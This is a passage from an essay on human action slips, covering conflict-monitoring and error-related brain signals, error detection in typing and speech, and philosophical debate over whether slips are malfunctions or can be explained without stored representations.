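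A stronger test concerned timing. If the ERN reflects conflict, a similar signal should appear on difficult trials that people get right, but before the response, while the two possible responses are still competing. Yeung and colleagues recorded from 16 participants and found a signal that peaked 88 milliseconds before correct responses to rows like SSHSS, while the ERN peaked 56 milliseconds after errors. The gap of 144 milliseconds matched the model's prediction exactly, and the two signals seemed to come from nearly the same place. The model predicted their size and duration less accurately.

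The model also explained a result that had seemed to refute it. Other researchers had found a larger ERN after errors on easy rows than on difficult ones, although difficult rows should produce more conflict. In the model, the outer letters of an easy row all support the correct response, so that response becomes active faster after an error and conflicts more strongly with the wrong one. The model does not explain why some researchers have also found a small negative voltage after correct responses. Rival explanations involve neither a mismatch nor conflict. Clay Holroyd and Michael Coles, for example, treat the ERN as a learning signal that reaches the anterior cingulate.

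If conflict is the signal, Norman's inference looks weaker. The model sometimes corrects an error within one to three cycles because the process that selected the wrong response continues and then selects the right one. People do this too. Rabbitt found corrections within 20 milliseconds of the error, which is too soon for someone to have detected the error and then planned a response. His participants corrected their errors in about 250 milliseconds, but took about 700 on average when asked to signal them with a separate key. So people can catch an error without a separate monitor, though they may need some further process to report it.

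In Norman and Shallice's two-level theory of control, a supervisory system intervenes when routine control isn't good enough, but they did not specify which events trigger it. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) point out in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* that without such an explanation, control becomes a little person in the head who "just knows" when to step in. A conflict signal could also serve as this trigger, and it would not require any understanding of the task.

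The person's goal is still necessary. In the flanker model, the correct response becomes active because an attention layer favours the middle letter, as the instructions require. The goal therefore helps produce one side of the conflict, even though nothing compares the response with the goal. A participant who completely forgot the instructions would have no conflict to detect.

For the same reason, conflict is a less promising explanation of how the driver notices his slip. In the earlier example, the activations after eight minutes are 0.64 for the exit schema and 0.70 for the usual-road schema, and he misses the exit. By the formula for two responses, conflict is about 0.90. After five minutes, the activations are 0.72 and 0.70, and he takes the exit, yet conflict is higher, at about 1.01, so conflict at the exit shows only that the two activations were close.

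Noticing a slip depends on whether the correct response gains strength after the error. In the laboratory it usually does, because the participant can keep processing the letters. Rabbitt and a colleague found that people corrected more errors when the stimulus stayed visible longer. Once the driver has passed the exit, the road ahead looks as it does on any other evening. Nothing in it activates the schema for the exit, so conflict should fade unless he happens to think of the fish.

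### Recordings from single neurons

A scalp electrode picks up the combined activity of a great many neurons, so it can't show whether some of them respond to errors and others to conflict. Recordings from inside the brain are more detailed. In monkeys, researchers found error-related activity in the anterior cingulate and, during an eye-movement task, in a neighbouring area called the supplementary eye field.

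In 2019, Zhongzheng Fu and colleagues reported recordings from epilepsy patients who did the Stroop colour-naming task with electrodes in their brains as part of their treatment. Some neurons responded when a patient made an error, although nobody had told the patient about it. These responses appeared first in the pre-supplementary motor area and about 50 milliseconds later in the nearby anterior cingulate. They were stronger on trials where the ERN recorded inside the brain was larger.

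This complicates the view that the signal starts in the anterior cingulate. In 2022 the same group reported results from two tasks with different kinds of conflict. They found neurons that carried information about errors and neurons that carried information about conflict. Some did so in both tasks and others in only one.

Neurons that respond to errors could exist even if the brain has no dedicated error detector. Yeung and colleagues proposed that the brain uses conflict to work out that an error has occurred, and these neurons could belong to a later stage of that process. To decide between the theories, researchers would need to know what drives the neurons, since either a comparison or a build-up of conflict could make them fire after a mistake.

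### Typing on an unreliable screen

In the flanker task, the response and its result are practically the same thing, since the participant only has to press a key. Typing lets researchers separate them, because a computer can change the word that appears on the screen without changing what the typist's fingers did.

In a 2010 study, the psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump had skilled typists type single words and see the result on a screen. Sometimes the computer secretly corrected a typist's error or inserted one into a word she had typed correctly. People usually slow down after an error, so the researchers measured how fast she typed after each kind of event. They also asked her whether she had typed the word correctly.

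| What the typist typed | What the screen showed | Typing speed afterwards | What she usually reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word | Correct word | No slowing | Correct |
| Error | Error | Slower | Error |
| Error | Correct word | Slower | Correct |
| Correct word | Error | No slowing | Error |

Typists took the blame for errors the computer had inserted and took credit for words it had corrected. Their typing speed, though, depended on what they had actually typed. Even when the researchers told them what the computer was doing, the typists still took credit for corrected words.

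Logan and Crump concluded that typists detect errors in two ways. One process tracks keystrokes and slows the hands after a wrong one. The other compares the word on the screen with the word the typist meant to type, and typists' reports of their errors depend mainly on this comparison. In Science News' *The fingers don't lie*, Logan suggests that the two processes may form a hierarchy, with a lower system doing the work and a higher one assigning credit and blame. Jonathan Cohen, who helped develop the conflict theory, says there that many psychologists had suspected that people detect errors in several ways, but nobody had established it.

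If typists slowed down merely because an error on the screen surprised them, they should also have slowed down after inserted errors, but they did not. It is harder to rule out that a typist who is having trouble with a word may type slowly and make errors for the same reason, in which case some of the slowing would not depend on detecting the error.

The two levels fit Norman's argument that a check can pass at one level and fail at another. Suppose a typist means to write "their" and, out of habit, types "there". Every finger may have gone to the right key for "there", so the process that monitors keystrokes would detect no error, and she would have to notice that the word was wrong. But the experiment doesn't show how the keystroke process works. It could compare each keystroke with the intended letter or respond to conflict between two letters that are active at once.

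### Corrections that people do not report

Typists can also correct an error without reporting it. In *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, Pinet and Nozari (2022) had people type spoken words of seven or eight letters, with 1.8 seconds for each word. After each word, the researchers asked participants whether they had made an error, and had told them that a corrected error still counted. They collected nearly 15,000 errors from two versions of the experiment.

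In the first version, participants used the backspace key on 900 of the trials with errors, and on 19% of these they said they had made no error. The second version was meant to rule out misunderstandings. Participants typed out their answer instead of pressing a single key, and anyone who had used the backspace key but reported no error was then asked whether they had tried to correct anything. The share of unreported corrections fell to about 10%, and in most of these cases participants still said no to the second question.

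Participants may have known about the corrections they didn't report and forgotten them a second later. Pinet and Nozari argue against this because people tend to remember the beginning and end of a list best, so forgetting should have made unreported corrections rarer at the beginning and end of a word, and they were no rarer there. This is rather indirect evidence about memory for one's own typing. Participants also claimed to have attempted a correction on 825 trials in which they never pressed backspace, so some of the unreported corrections may be careless answers.

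But careless answers would not easily explain the timing. Participants pressed the backspace key and typed the new letter slightly faster when they did not report the correction. Their typing speed before the error and after the correction did not differ reliably. Participants also left 23% of the corrections that produced the right word unreported, against 11% of those that did not. Pinet and Nozari suggest that the typist replaces the wrong letter with the next most active one. If only one other letter is active, it is probably the right one, and she finishes the correction before she attends to it. If several are active, choosing between them takes longer, which gives her time to become aware of the problem.

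This is another way to fix an error without consulting the goal, but like conflict, it works only if the right letter is already active. A typist who has lost track of which word she is typing can't recover the word by choosing the next most active letter.

### Listening to one's own speech

The idea that agents check their output against an intention has been worked out most fully for speech. The psychologist Willem Levelt proposed in 1983 that speakers find their errors with the same system they use to understand other people. A speaker hears what she says, works out what it means, and checks whether she intended to say it. An inner loop checks her inner speech in the same way before she says the words aloud. *Brain Structures and Cognitive Abilities Important for the Self-Monitoring of Speech Errors* notes that the theory is economical because it needs no separate system just for detecting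 one's own errors.

It also provides the kind of comparison that Norman thought necessary. The comprehension system turns sounds back into a meaning, which can be compared with the intended message at the same level.

In 2011, Nazbanou Nozari, Gary Dell and Myrna Schwartz proposed a different mechanism for inner monitoring. When someone is about to say "dog", related words such as "cat" are partly active too. The closer "cat" comes to being as active as "dog", the greater the conflict and the more likely an error. Speech sounds can conflict in the same way. As in the flanker task, the anterior cingulate could detect the conflict without knowing what the speaker wanted to say.

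The idea has forerunners. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* describes earlier theories that placed monitors at several stages of speech production. It also describes a theory by MacKay, which needed no special monitoring device either, but did require unusual activation within the production system to make the speaker conscious of her error.

Nozari, Dell and Schwartz drew their main evidence from people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Levelt's theory seems to predict that people who understand speech well will also be good at catching their own errors. But some patients with aphasia understand speech well and miss their own errors, while others understand it poorly and catch them. In the patients that Nozari and her colleagues tested, the ability to detect errors was strongly related to how well the speech production system worked, as estimated with a computer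 model, and not significantly related to comprehension.

This is a serious difficulty for a theory that relies on comprehension alone, though failing to find a relationship is weaker evidence than finding one. It is less serious for a theory that combines comprehension with conflict detection. Nozari, Dell and Schwartz accept that people monitor their overt speech through comprehension. According to *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, a defence of Levelt's approach by the psychologist Ardi Roelofs, the disagreement is about what happens before words are spoken. Levelt's approach uses the same mechanism to monitor inner and overt speech, while the conflict account uses a different mechanism for each.

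Later papers disagreed partly over what Levelt's theory says. In *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, Nozari reads it as describing an attentional process, like listening to someone else talk. Roelofs (2020), in *On (Correctly Representing) Comprehension-Based Monitoring in Speaking*, replies that its defining feature is the use of the comprehension system, which need not be conscious or deliberate. If he is right, quick and unconscious corrections are not evidence against the theory.

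Some of Norman's examples suggest that speakers notice their slips in more than one way. A person looking for somewhere to eat said "They have Chinee—Japa—Mexican food to go". She broke off both wrong words, which fits a process that begins before she has heard much of either, whether an inner loop or a conflict signal. Another speaker, who had been thinking of putting a badminton court in the yard, complained of not being very good at badminton any more. She kept saying "badminton" when a puzzled listener asked what she meant, and realised that she had meant table tennis only after a further question. Perhaps she was not listening to herself, or perhaps "table tennis" was too weakly active to conflict with anything.

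Neither explanation easily fits every case. Two people had agreed to keep a pair of scissors for cutting hair. When one of them saw the other using it on loose threads, she objected that it was a hair comb. Her companion apologised and fetched another pair. A minute or two later, with no further conversation, the woman who had objected said she had meant hair scissors. By then the sound of her words was long gone, and any conflict between "comb" and "scissors" in her speech production should have gone too. Most likely, she remembered what she had said, still knew what she had meant, and noticed the difference.

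## Is a slip a malfunction?

The fish-store driver's slip can look like a malfunction because he had the right intention and knew the way, but still drove past the exit. We would call a lift faulty if it stopped at the fourth floor whenever someone pressed the button for the third.

The reasoning behind this goes roughly as follows:

1. The driver still had the right intention when he reached the exit.
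2. If the path from his intention to his movements had been faultless, he would have turned off.
3. He did not turn off, so the path failed.
4. A thing can fail only if there is something it is supposed to do.
5. So the path has something it is supposed to do, and in a slip it malfunctions.

The first step is part of what makes the drive a slip. The second step is less secure, because "faultless" can mean two things. If a faultless path is one that always produces what the person intends, the second step is true by definition, and saying that the path was not faultless only repeats that he slipped. If a faultless path is one in which every part does what it is supposed to do, the step makes a real claim about the mind that could be false.

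When a smoke alarm goes off because someone has burned the toast, there is no fire and nobody wanted the noise, but every part of the alarm has worked as it should. The manufacturer could have made it less sensitive, but then it would have missed some fires. By contrast, an alarm that stays silent in a real fire because a contact has corroded has malfunctioned.

The driver's slip could be like the alarm set off by toast. In the earlier example, the usual-road schema is slightly more active than the exit schema eight minutes after he last thought of the fish. Contention scheduling should give control to the more active schema, and it does. His hands carry out their commands. The supervisory bias has faded at the same rate as on evenings when he made the turn. The example is invented, so it shows only that a slip without a malfunction is possible.

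The fourth step looks right, but it leaves open where the standard comes from. The driver's intention sets a standard for the drive, but the conclusion requires a standard for the parts of his mind that produced the drive, and those parts did not intend anything.

A part that fails to do its job may not have malfunctioned. Garson (2013), in *The Functional Sense of Mechanism*, points out that calling something broken usually implies that its own constitution prevents it from working. An unplugged blender can't blend, but it isn't broken. Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Malfunction Defended*, similarly distinguishes malfunctioning from merely failing to perform. She reports that the philosopher Ruth Millikan came to think that true malfunctions are very rare, if they happen at all, and that things usually fail because conditions are wrong for them. The driver's brain could have produced the turn,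 since a passenger mentioning dinner would have been enough to prompt it.

### Three accounts of "supposed to"

Millikan and Karen Neander developed the selected-effects account, on which a part is supposed to do whatever explains why natural selection kept it. Sullivan-Bissett illustrates it with the peppered moths of Manchester. Before 1850, pale moths were hard for birds to see against the lichen-covered tree trunks. Industrial soot then killed the lichen and darkened the trunks, so birds ate the pale moths, while dark wings hid the moths that had them. The dark moths left more offspring, which inherited their wings, and dark moths went from about 1% of the population to 99%. That history gives dark wings the function of camouflage.

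Selection never favoured driving to fish stores, but it may have favoured a general system for turning intentions into actions, with the driver's own intention supplying the destination. If so, the system did not do its job at the exit. But selection may equally have favoured a system that handles familiar tasks with little effort and leaves attention free for other things, in which case the system did its job. We have no detailed record of how selection shaped the control of action, so we cannot tell from this account which description is right.

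It gives a clearer answer about the habit. Garson mentions that operant conditioning, in which an animal learns from the consequences of its behaviour, can count as a selection process in a broad sense. In that sense, the driver's routine was selected because it had taken him home many times, and it did not malfunction when it took him home again on the evening of the slip.

In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) proposed an account that does not depend on history, in which a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. According to *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* (2023), accounts like Cummins's emphasise how a complex system works, while historical accounts are mainly meant to explain why a part exists. Millikan herself treats both notions of function as apparently useful in biology.

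On Cummins's account, the function of the driver's routine depends on which capacity we want to explain. If we want to explain how he carries out his intentions, its function is to fill in steps he does not think about. But its function is to take him past the exit if we want to explain his tendency to slip, and it performed that function that evening.

Garson considers this too permissive. Pest toxicologists study how to kill pests, so on Cummins's account they should be able to say that a pest's body has the function of absorbing poison. But they write in their journals that poisons impair or disrupt normal functions. Garson also doubts that the account can make sense of malfunction. For Cummins a function is a disposition, so a part that loses the disposition also loses the function and can't malfunction by failing to perform it.

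A theorist can avoid this second problem by looking at what parts of a given kind usually do. *Mechanistic Explanations and Teleological Functions* (2023) defines a function as a typical way in which items of a type contribute to an activity of the system containing them. An individual item can then fail to do what items of its type typically do. Routines typically help people get where they want to go, and the driver's does so on most evenings, so one missed exit does not make it defective.

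Garson's own proposal is that something is a mechanism for an activity only if that activity is its function, so the heart is a mechanism for circulating blood but not for heart disease. Disease typically results when something disrupts a mechanism for something useful. He thinks this way of talking helps researchers. For example, anencephaly and spina bifida are birth defects in which the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord does not fold properly. A researcher who looked for a separate mechanism behind each could miss what they have in common, whereas one who starts with normal folding can ask what would happen if it went wrong somewhere else.

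On Garson's view, we explain a missed exit by reference to the mechanism for carrying out intentions, and there is no mechanism for missing exits. Norman used much the same strategy when he classified slips by where they arise in the sequence that normally produces correct actions.

Another of Garson's examples suggests that not every slip is a disruption. A dolphin's fin can catch in a net and entangle the dolphin. Entanglement is not the fin's function, but nothing is wrong with the fin, so a working mechanism can have bad effects. Garson's proposal also depends on a separate theory of what functions are. He allows several candidates, including selected effects and current contributions to fitness, but excludes Cummins's. His proposal therefore can't determine on its own whether the driver's slip is a malfunction.

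Garson's *Putting History Back into Mechanisms* ties functions more closely to the past. If an exact duplicate of a person came into existence by chance, its heart would pump blood but would have no mechanism for pumping, because the duplicate would have the wrong history. By the same reasoning, nothing in a chance duplicate of the driver could malfunction. Yet the duplicate would drive past the exit just as the driver did, with an apparently identical plan to buy fish, and it seems odd to deny that the duplicate had slipped.

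Some representationalists would reject this argument that slips can occur without malfunctions. As Sullivan-Bissett explains, teleosemantic theories hold that mental states get their content from biological functions. If such a theory is right and functions depend on history, the duplicate has no intention about fish that its action could depart from. A representational theory may therefore need functions to explain what intentions are about, whether or not slips are malfunctions.

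### Can a damaged part keep its function?

The philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies argues that selected-effects theories rule out malfunction. If he is right, this would be a serious problem, because the theories' supporters often claim that only history can explain how a part can be supposed to do something it can't do.

Sullivan-Bissett presents the argument as a dilemma about which things belong to a functional category. If the category for the moths included every kind of wing colouring, pale wings would have the function of hiding moths on sooty trees, which is wrong, since selection worked against them. So the category should include only the successful variant. But if pumping is the successful property that defines the category for hearts, a heart that can't pump does not belong to it. That heart then has no function of pumping and cannot malfunction.

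Maarten Franssen, whom Sullivan-Bissett cites, replies that selection can favor a kind even if some of its past members failed. Hearts persisted because of what they contributed on average, and some ancestral hearts presumably worked poorly. If the kind always included failures, a present failure can belong to it too.

Sullivan-Bissett gives two further replies. The first limits the argument to defects that are present from the start. A heart that once pumped had the successful property, so it joined the category, and Davies gives no argument that it must leave when disease stops it. Her second reply covers congenital defects by changing what membership requires. On her account, a part has a function if it meets two conditions:

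- It has one of a range of physical structures associated with that kind of part.
- It descends from a part that had such a structure, could perform the function, and was selected for performing it.

An organ can have roughly the right structure and still perform badly. Most mutations that cause Holt-Oram syndrome stop the body from making a protein that helps the heart develop, often leaving a defect in the wall between its two sides. The heart pumps less well, but it counts as a malfunctioning heart because its structure is close enough to that of other hearts, whereas a shapeless lump of tissue would not count. Sullivan-Bissett accepts that the boundary is vague, and suggests drawing it by how far the activity of the relevant genes departs from the activity that produced working hearts in the past.

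These replies seem good enough to explain slips, and the dispute affects fewer slips than one might expect. Davies's argument is about parts that can't do their job. The driver's brain could have taken him off the main road, so even on Davies's strict reading its parts keep their functions. The argument matters more for HH, the patient with frontal-lobe damage who poured oatmeal into his coffee. If Davies were right, the damaged tissue would have no function to fail at, which is hard to believe. But HH's problems began in adulthood, so the first of Sullivan-Bissett's replies would cover him.

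### Amaya on glitches

Amaya thinks that most slips are not malfunctions. He discusses the question because his argument from slips draws conclusions about action in general. A critic could object that slips are glitches, and that nobody should study how a thing normally works by looking at cases where it breaks. Amaya notes that the philosopher Anton Ford comes close to this objection when he compares the theorist of action to an anatomist, who studies mainly healthy bodies.

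Amaya grants that glitches are a poor guide to normal functioning, but denies that slips are glitches. He distinguishes a standard for performances from a standard for the processes that lead to them. The first requires an action to reveal what the agent intends and believes. We use the second to tell normal processing from impaired processing. A normal process can lead to a bad performance, just as someone with an impairment can get a task right.

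| | The performance succeeds | The performance fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal process** | The driver remembers the fish and takes the exit | The driver follows his habit and misses it |
| **Impaired process** | A patient with brain damage makes a cup of coffee correctly | HH pours oatmeal into his coffee mug |

The argument that slips are malfunctions rests on an inference from a failed action to a faulty process. If actions and the processes that produce them are judged by separate standards, that inference needs further evidence about the process.

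Amaya models his account on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's research on reasoning. Their participants made judgements that violated basic principles of probability. The participants seemed to be using heuristics, rules of thumb that serve people reasonably well in more natural situations, rather than attempting the correct calculation and getting it wrong.

As an illustration, suppose a room holds 10 engineers and 90 teachers, and a description of one of them is four times as likely to fit an engineer as a teacher. Someone who goes by resemblance will guess that the person is an engineer. The probability is only

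(4 × 10) / (4 × 10 + 1 × 90) ≈ 31%.

With equal numbers of engineers and teachers, the same rule would be right 80% of the time. The person applies it equally well in both rooms. (Some psychologists dispute Kahneman and Tversky's interpretation of their results, but Amaya needs only the possibility of a good process with a bad result.)

He thinks habits work similarly. They make up for the limit on how much people can keep in mind, but they reduce flexibility, because habits reflect the past and can be wrong for a new situation. Familiar associations between words are also too coarse to produce the right word every time. Amaya concludes that slips are side effects of a psychology that lets people act efficiently. He also doubts that there is a foolproof process for a slip to interrupt, since reasoning and applying one's conclusions are themselves things people do and can get wrong.

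The comparison with heuristics has a weakness. A person who judges by resemblance often doesn't know the correct answer, but the driver knew the way to the store. His process failed to use information he already had, which looks more like a fault than using a rough rule when no better one is available. Amaya would say that a mind with limited attention must leave most of its knowledge unused at any moment. This plausibly explains why some knowledge stays inactive, but it doesn't show that it was reasonable for the driver's knowledge of the route to be inactive at the exit.

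Whether the habit is efficient depends on how much attention it saves. Suppose the driver goes to the fish store ten times a year, and the drive to the exit takes 25 minutes. Keeping the fish in mind would take 250 minutes of attention a year. If he lets his mind wander and misses the exit twice, at 20 minutes each, he loses 40 minutes. On these invented figures, the occasional slip is worth it. A police officer who draws the wrong weapon once in a thousand times may have an equally efficient routine, measured by attention saved, but that one error can kill someone. There it makes more sense to change the training or the equipment than to look for something broken in the officer.

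Hardwick's and Clark's experiments on habit also fit the idea of a trade-off, since slower responses went with fewer slips in both. These results support Amaya, because it is not obvious why a little more time should reduce slips if a malfunction causes them. They don't rule out his critics' view, though, since a faulty mechanism can also do better when it runs slowly.

Biologists face a similar question about other animals. Oderberg, Hill and colleagues argue in *Biological Mistake Theory and the Question of Function* (2024) that mistakes are not just a kind of malfunction. A broody hen that tries to hatch a golf ball is making a mistake, but she isn't ill or injured, and hens can't tell such objects from eggs. A frog that leaps too late at an insect also makes a mistake without anything in it breaking down. The frog can do better next time, but as far as is known, nobody can train the hen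 out of her error.

The driver resembles the frog more than the hen, since he has the ability he failed to use, but the parallel is only partial. Oderberg and colleagues count something as a mistake if it threatens an organism's ability to act effectively in its environment, and going without fish for an evening hardly does that. A slip is judged against the agent's intention, which can be trivial or even harmful to the agent.

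The philosophers John Matthewson and Paul Griffiths describe a category they call "heuristic failure", in which nothing has broken and the environment is suitable, but an organism still ends up worse off because it had to develop on imperfect information. For example, a water flea born with protective armour after its predators have declined wastes resources on the armour. Growing armour helps only if conditions stay as they were, and much the same is true of a driver's reliance on his routine.

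Frost instead holds that some capacities are fallible, meaning they have imperfect exercises as well as perfect ones. A mistake is an imperfect exercise that rules out success on that occasion. So a person can slip while still exercising her capacity to do what she has in mind, without another process taking over. Frost agrees with Amaya that error is part of the mind's normal working. But he thinks such a capacity is inherently directed at success, so a theory that described only the process, and treated hitting and missing the exit as equally good outputs, would leave that out.

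### Four ways to miss the exit

The driver could have missed the exit for several reasons, and whether the slip counts as a malfunction depends on the reason. In the table below, the column for Amaya extends his standard for processes to cases he does not discuss.

| What happened | Selected effects | Contribution to a capacity | Function of a mechanism | Amaya's standard for processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
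| A practised habit won | Not a malfunction if selection favoured relying on habits | Not a malfunction | Not a malfunction, but a side effect | Normal |
| Random noise tipped the selection | Malfunction only if the noise leaves the system unable to do its job | Malfunction only if the part falls short of its typical contribution | Malfunction only if the noise disrupts the mechanism | Normal at ordinary levels |
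| The intention lost activation | Malfunction only if the system can't hold intentions as long as it should | Malfunction only if it fades unusually fast | Malfunction only if the mechanism for holding it is impaired | Normal at the usual rate |
| Brain damage | Malfunction, given a reply to Davies | Malfunction on the typical-contribution version, but hard to call one on Cummins's | Malfunction | Impaired |

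Noise makes it hard to say whether a slip is a malfunction, because even a healthy system contains some, as the coffee program does when it makes no errors. In the fish-store example, a tiny fluctuation can be enough to send the driver home. Contention scheduling would still be choosing the more active schema, and the fluctuation would only have changed which schema was more active.

Whether a slip counts as a malfunction can depend on the amount of noise. Botvinick and Plaut's network became gradually more disorganised as noise increased. At the highest levels it was plainly malfunctioning, but there was no clear point at which the malfunction began.

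A theory of function could define malfunction by how often a part should succeed. *Teleological Functions* (2021) defends the view that functions are contributions to an organism's goals, and holds that each function has a proper rate of performance, the rate needed to fulfill those goals under the circumstances. On this view, a perfectly healthy driver can miss an exit now and then, but a driver who missed every exit would have a problem, even if each error on its own looked just like an ordinary slip. The diary study of healthy volunteers gives a rough idea of the usual rate of slips. Whether that is also the proper rate depends on what people would have to give up to slip less often.

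The same reasoning applies to a decaying intention. If the driver had lost the intention completely, he would not have slipped, because he would have had no governing intention to act against. He slips because the plan's influence on his behaviour fades while the plan remains in memory. Some fading is probably useful, since a plan that stayed fully active would compete with everything else he had to do on the road.

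In the worked example, the bias halves every ten minutes, and habit takes over after just under six. Suppose that an injury makes it halve every two minutes instead. The habit now wins once the bias falls below 0.40, which happens after

2 × log₂(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 1.2 minutes.

A driver with this injury would miss the exit whenever he thought of something else for a little over a minute. If both drivers miss it and drive home after ten minutes of distraction, their errors look identical. To find out which driver is impaired, we would have to observe them after three minutes of distraction, when only the injured one would miss the exit.

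Of the four cases, brain damage is the clearest malfunction, but the errors it causes are the hardest to classify as slips. HH, a patient with brain damage, kept making errors at breakfast. Some may have been slips, since he could still complete parts of the task, but the more a patient loses the ability to organise actions, the less her errors fit the definition of a slip.

A slip requires an ability to do the right thing, while a malfunction, in Garson's sense, requires an inability. The two are still compatible, because the ability belongs to the person and the inability to one of the person's parts, perhaps only for a moment. After a night without sleep, the driver's attention might be unable to hold any plan for more than a few seconds, although he could still go to the store if someone reminded him. His slip would then result from a malfunction, at least if attention is supposed to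 hold a plan for longer than that.

Slips do not require a malfunction, but they do require that intentions reliably influence action, even if a habit sometimes takes over. If the driver's intentions had no reliable influence on where he went, nothing he did would count as an attempt to reach the store, so arriving at home would not be a failed attempt. The original argument is right that the path from intention to movement has a function, but wrong to treat one failure to perform it as a sign of damage. A scientist who compared the driver's brain on the evening he bought fish with the evening he forgot might find that every part worked the same way and that the only difference was how long ago he had last thought about dinner.

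## Can slips be explained without stored representations?

The explanations so far assume that the driver stores a plan to buy fish, and that the plan loses its influence at the exit. Some psychologists and philosophers think people can have beliefs and intentions without storing anything of that kind. They still have to explain how he came to drive home and why that was a mistake.

### Competing responses

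Behaviourists try to explain what people do by their surroundings and past learning, without inner states that carry content. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner discusses slips of the tongue at length in *Verbal Behavior* (1957). In his terms, every response has a strength, which is roughly how likely the person is to give it. When two responses are about equally strong at the same moment, they can fuse. Skinner quotes Lewis Carroll's example of someone who decides to say both "fuming" and "furious" but leaves open which comes first. If that person's mind is perfectly balanced, they will say "frumious".

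Skinner often traces the strength of a response to a particular source. One man telephoned a Mr Brenner, heard a voice say "Linwood speaking", and asked for "Mr. Brenwood". Someone looking at an amount too big for a teaspoon and too small for a tablespoon called it a "teablespoonful". Some students who had to answer D or O in an exam wrote a letter that the instructor could not read as either, presumably because they didn't know the answer and both responses were equally strong. He adds that illness, tiredness, alcohol and strong competing behaviour make blends more likely.

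The driver stayed on the main road rather than blending that response with taking the exit. Skinner also thinks that a person will give one response whole if it is much stronger than the other. He treats intrusions of whole responses separately from blends, but this idea about strength extends easily to the fish-store case. Hundreds of arrivals at home had strengthened the response of staying on the main road. Talking about fish at lunch strengthened turning off, though not as much, and nothing at the exit strengthened it further. This explanation is close to contention scheduling, with strength in place of activation.

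Norman complained that behaviouristic classifications, which sort errors into categories such as omissions and substitutions, hide the mechanisms that produce them and soon become unwieldy. The driver's slip could be classed as an omission, because he left out a turn, or as a substitution, because he went to a different place instead. Someone who forgets to stop at the bank leaves out the same step as someone who decides not to bother, but only the person who forgot has slipped.

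The complaint is fair, but it doesn't apply to Skinner. He mentions an early classification of slips by the psychologist F. L. Wells that included omission, substitution, and types based on the order of the sounds. Skinner comments that order seems to matter less than two responses being strong at the same time.

Skinner has more trouble explaining why the result is an error. The driver makes the stronger response both on the evening he buys fish and on the evening he forgets, and the strengths of the responses don't make either outcome a mistake. Defining an error as a response that brings no reward, as a behaviourist might, doesn't solve this problem, because a wasted trip to a closed store is not a slip, and the driver would still have slipped if a good dinner had been waiting at home.

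A better option uses what Skinner calls editing, in which speakers reject or correct their own responses. A man asked for the time saw that it was 5:16, began to say "Fif-", and changed it to "Five-sixteen". Perhaps an error is a response that the person would correct if she noticed it. This correctly counts the driver's slip as an error, since he turns his car round. But he would have nothing to correct on an evening when he meant to go home, and the behaviourist has to say how the two evenings already differ while the driver is still on the road.

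The conversation about fish distinguishes the evening of the slip from the driver's other evenings, but it isn't enough to make what he did a slip. He could have had the same conversation and then decided at three o'clock, without telling anyone, not to get the fish. His surroundings, past rewards and movements would have been the same, but he would have made no mistake. The difference lies in the state he is in, even if he never shows it. Slips therefore count against a crude behaviourism that allows only surroundings, past rewards and movements.

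The linguist Noam Chomsky made a more general objection in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959). He was surprised by how simple Skinner thought the causes of behaviour were, not by Skinner's restriction to observable events. Skinner's explanation of slips depends almost entirely on the strength of responses. Unless someone can measure strength separately from the outcome, saying "the stronger response won" only reports which response occurred. Skinner admitted that he had no measure delicate enough to show that two responses were equally strong. Schema theories have a similar weakness when nobody has measured the schemas' activations.

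### Ryle on absence of mind

Gilbert Ryle also wanted to explain behaviour without hidden inner events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, people generally take him to have defended philosophical behaviourism, the view that statements about the mind are really about behaviour and dispositions to behave. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, thinks this label is wrong, because Ryle also held that believers are disposed to feel, imagine and think in certain ways.

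In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle argues that driving carefully is one activity done in a ready frame of mind, rather than two activities, driving and watching oneself drive. Watching can itself be careful or careless, so if doing something carefully always required a second act of watching, that act would need watching too, and so on without end. Nor can a driver hand over the controls and go on exercising care. A careful driver can be ready for a donkey bolting out of a side street without having thought of one.

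People pay heed, as Ryle puts it, to something in particular. A pupil and a proofreader may both be told to read a paragraph carefully, but the pupil should follow the argument and the proofreader should find the misprints. Each can do the job well and miss what the other would notice. Similarly, the fish-store driver would have braked for the donkey because he was paying heed to the traffic. His driving looked competent because he was absent-minded only about where he was going.

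Ryle can also describe how the driver notices his slip. He compares people to players who have learned to be their own referees. A good referee doesn't blow his whistle all the time, but he is ready to when the game calls for it. The driver wasn't ready to catch his mistake at the exit, but he was ready by the time he reached his driveway. On this account, he doesn't need an inner monitor that runs for the whole journey.

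But why was the driver not ready at the exit? Ryle discusses the remark "You would miss the last train", which reports an error and adds that it was just like the person to make it. That explanation may suit someone who is always missing trains, but reliable drivers also slip. Nor does Ryle's account explain why interrupting people in the middle of a subtask causes more slips than interrupting them at the end. A follower of Ryle could reply that he was explaining what absent-mindedness is, and that psychologists can look for its causes. This division of labour seems reasonable, but psychologists would still have to explain how the driver got home.

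### Excusing a deviation from the pattern

Eric Schwitzgebel has developed the best-known recent version of dispositionalism. On his view, to believe something is to match a dispositional stereotype closely enough and in the right respects. The stereotype is the set of ways people with that belief typically act, think and feel. It doesn't matter what produces these dispositions, so a believer could in principle have almost any internal structure.

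One of Schwitzgebel's examples closely resembles the fish-store case. Moore and Botterill (2023) retell it in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* to criticise him. Ben gets an email telling him that a bridge on his way to work will be closed. He might groan about it to his wife, picture the closed bridge and start to plan another route. The next morning he takes his usual road to the bridge. Schwitzgebel says that Ben largely matches the stereotype for believing that the bridge is closed, and partly matches the one for believing that it is open. On his view, once we have described all of Ben's dispositions, there is no further fact about what Ben really believes.

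A dispositionalist can treat the driver's intention in the same way. If a passenger had asked, the driver would have said he was going to buy fish. He would have been surprised to hear that he was about to arrive home. He fits the pattern except at the exit, and one exception need not mean that he only half intended to go.

Schwitzgebel also allows for exceptions in advance by saying that the dispositions hold only if other things are equal. He compares beliefs to character traits. A hot-tempered man may keep quiet in front of a stern superior and still be hot-tempered. But there has to be some explanation of why he kept quiet, or anyone could count as hot-tempered.

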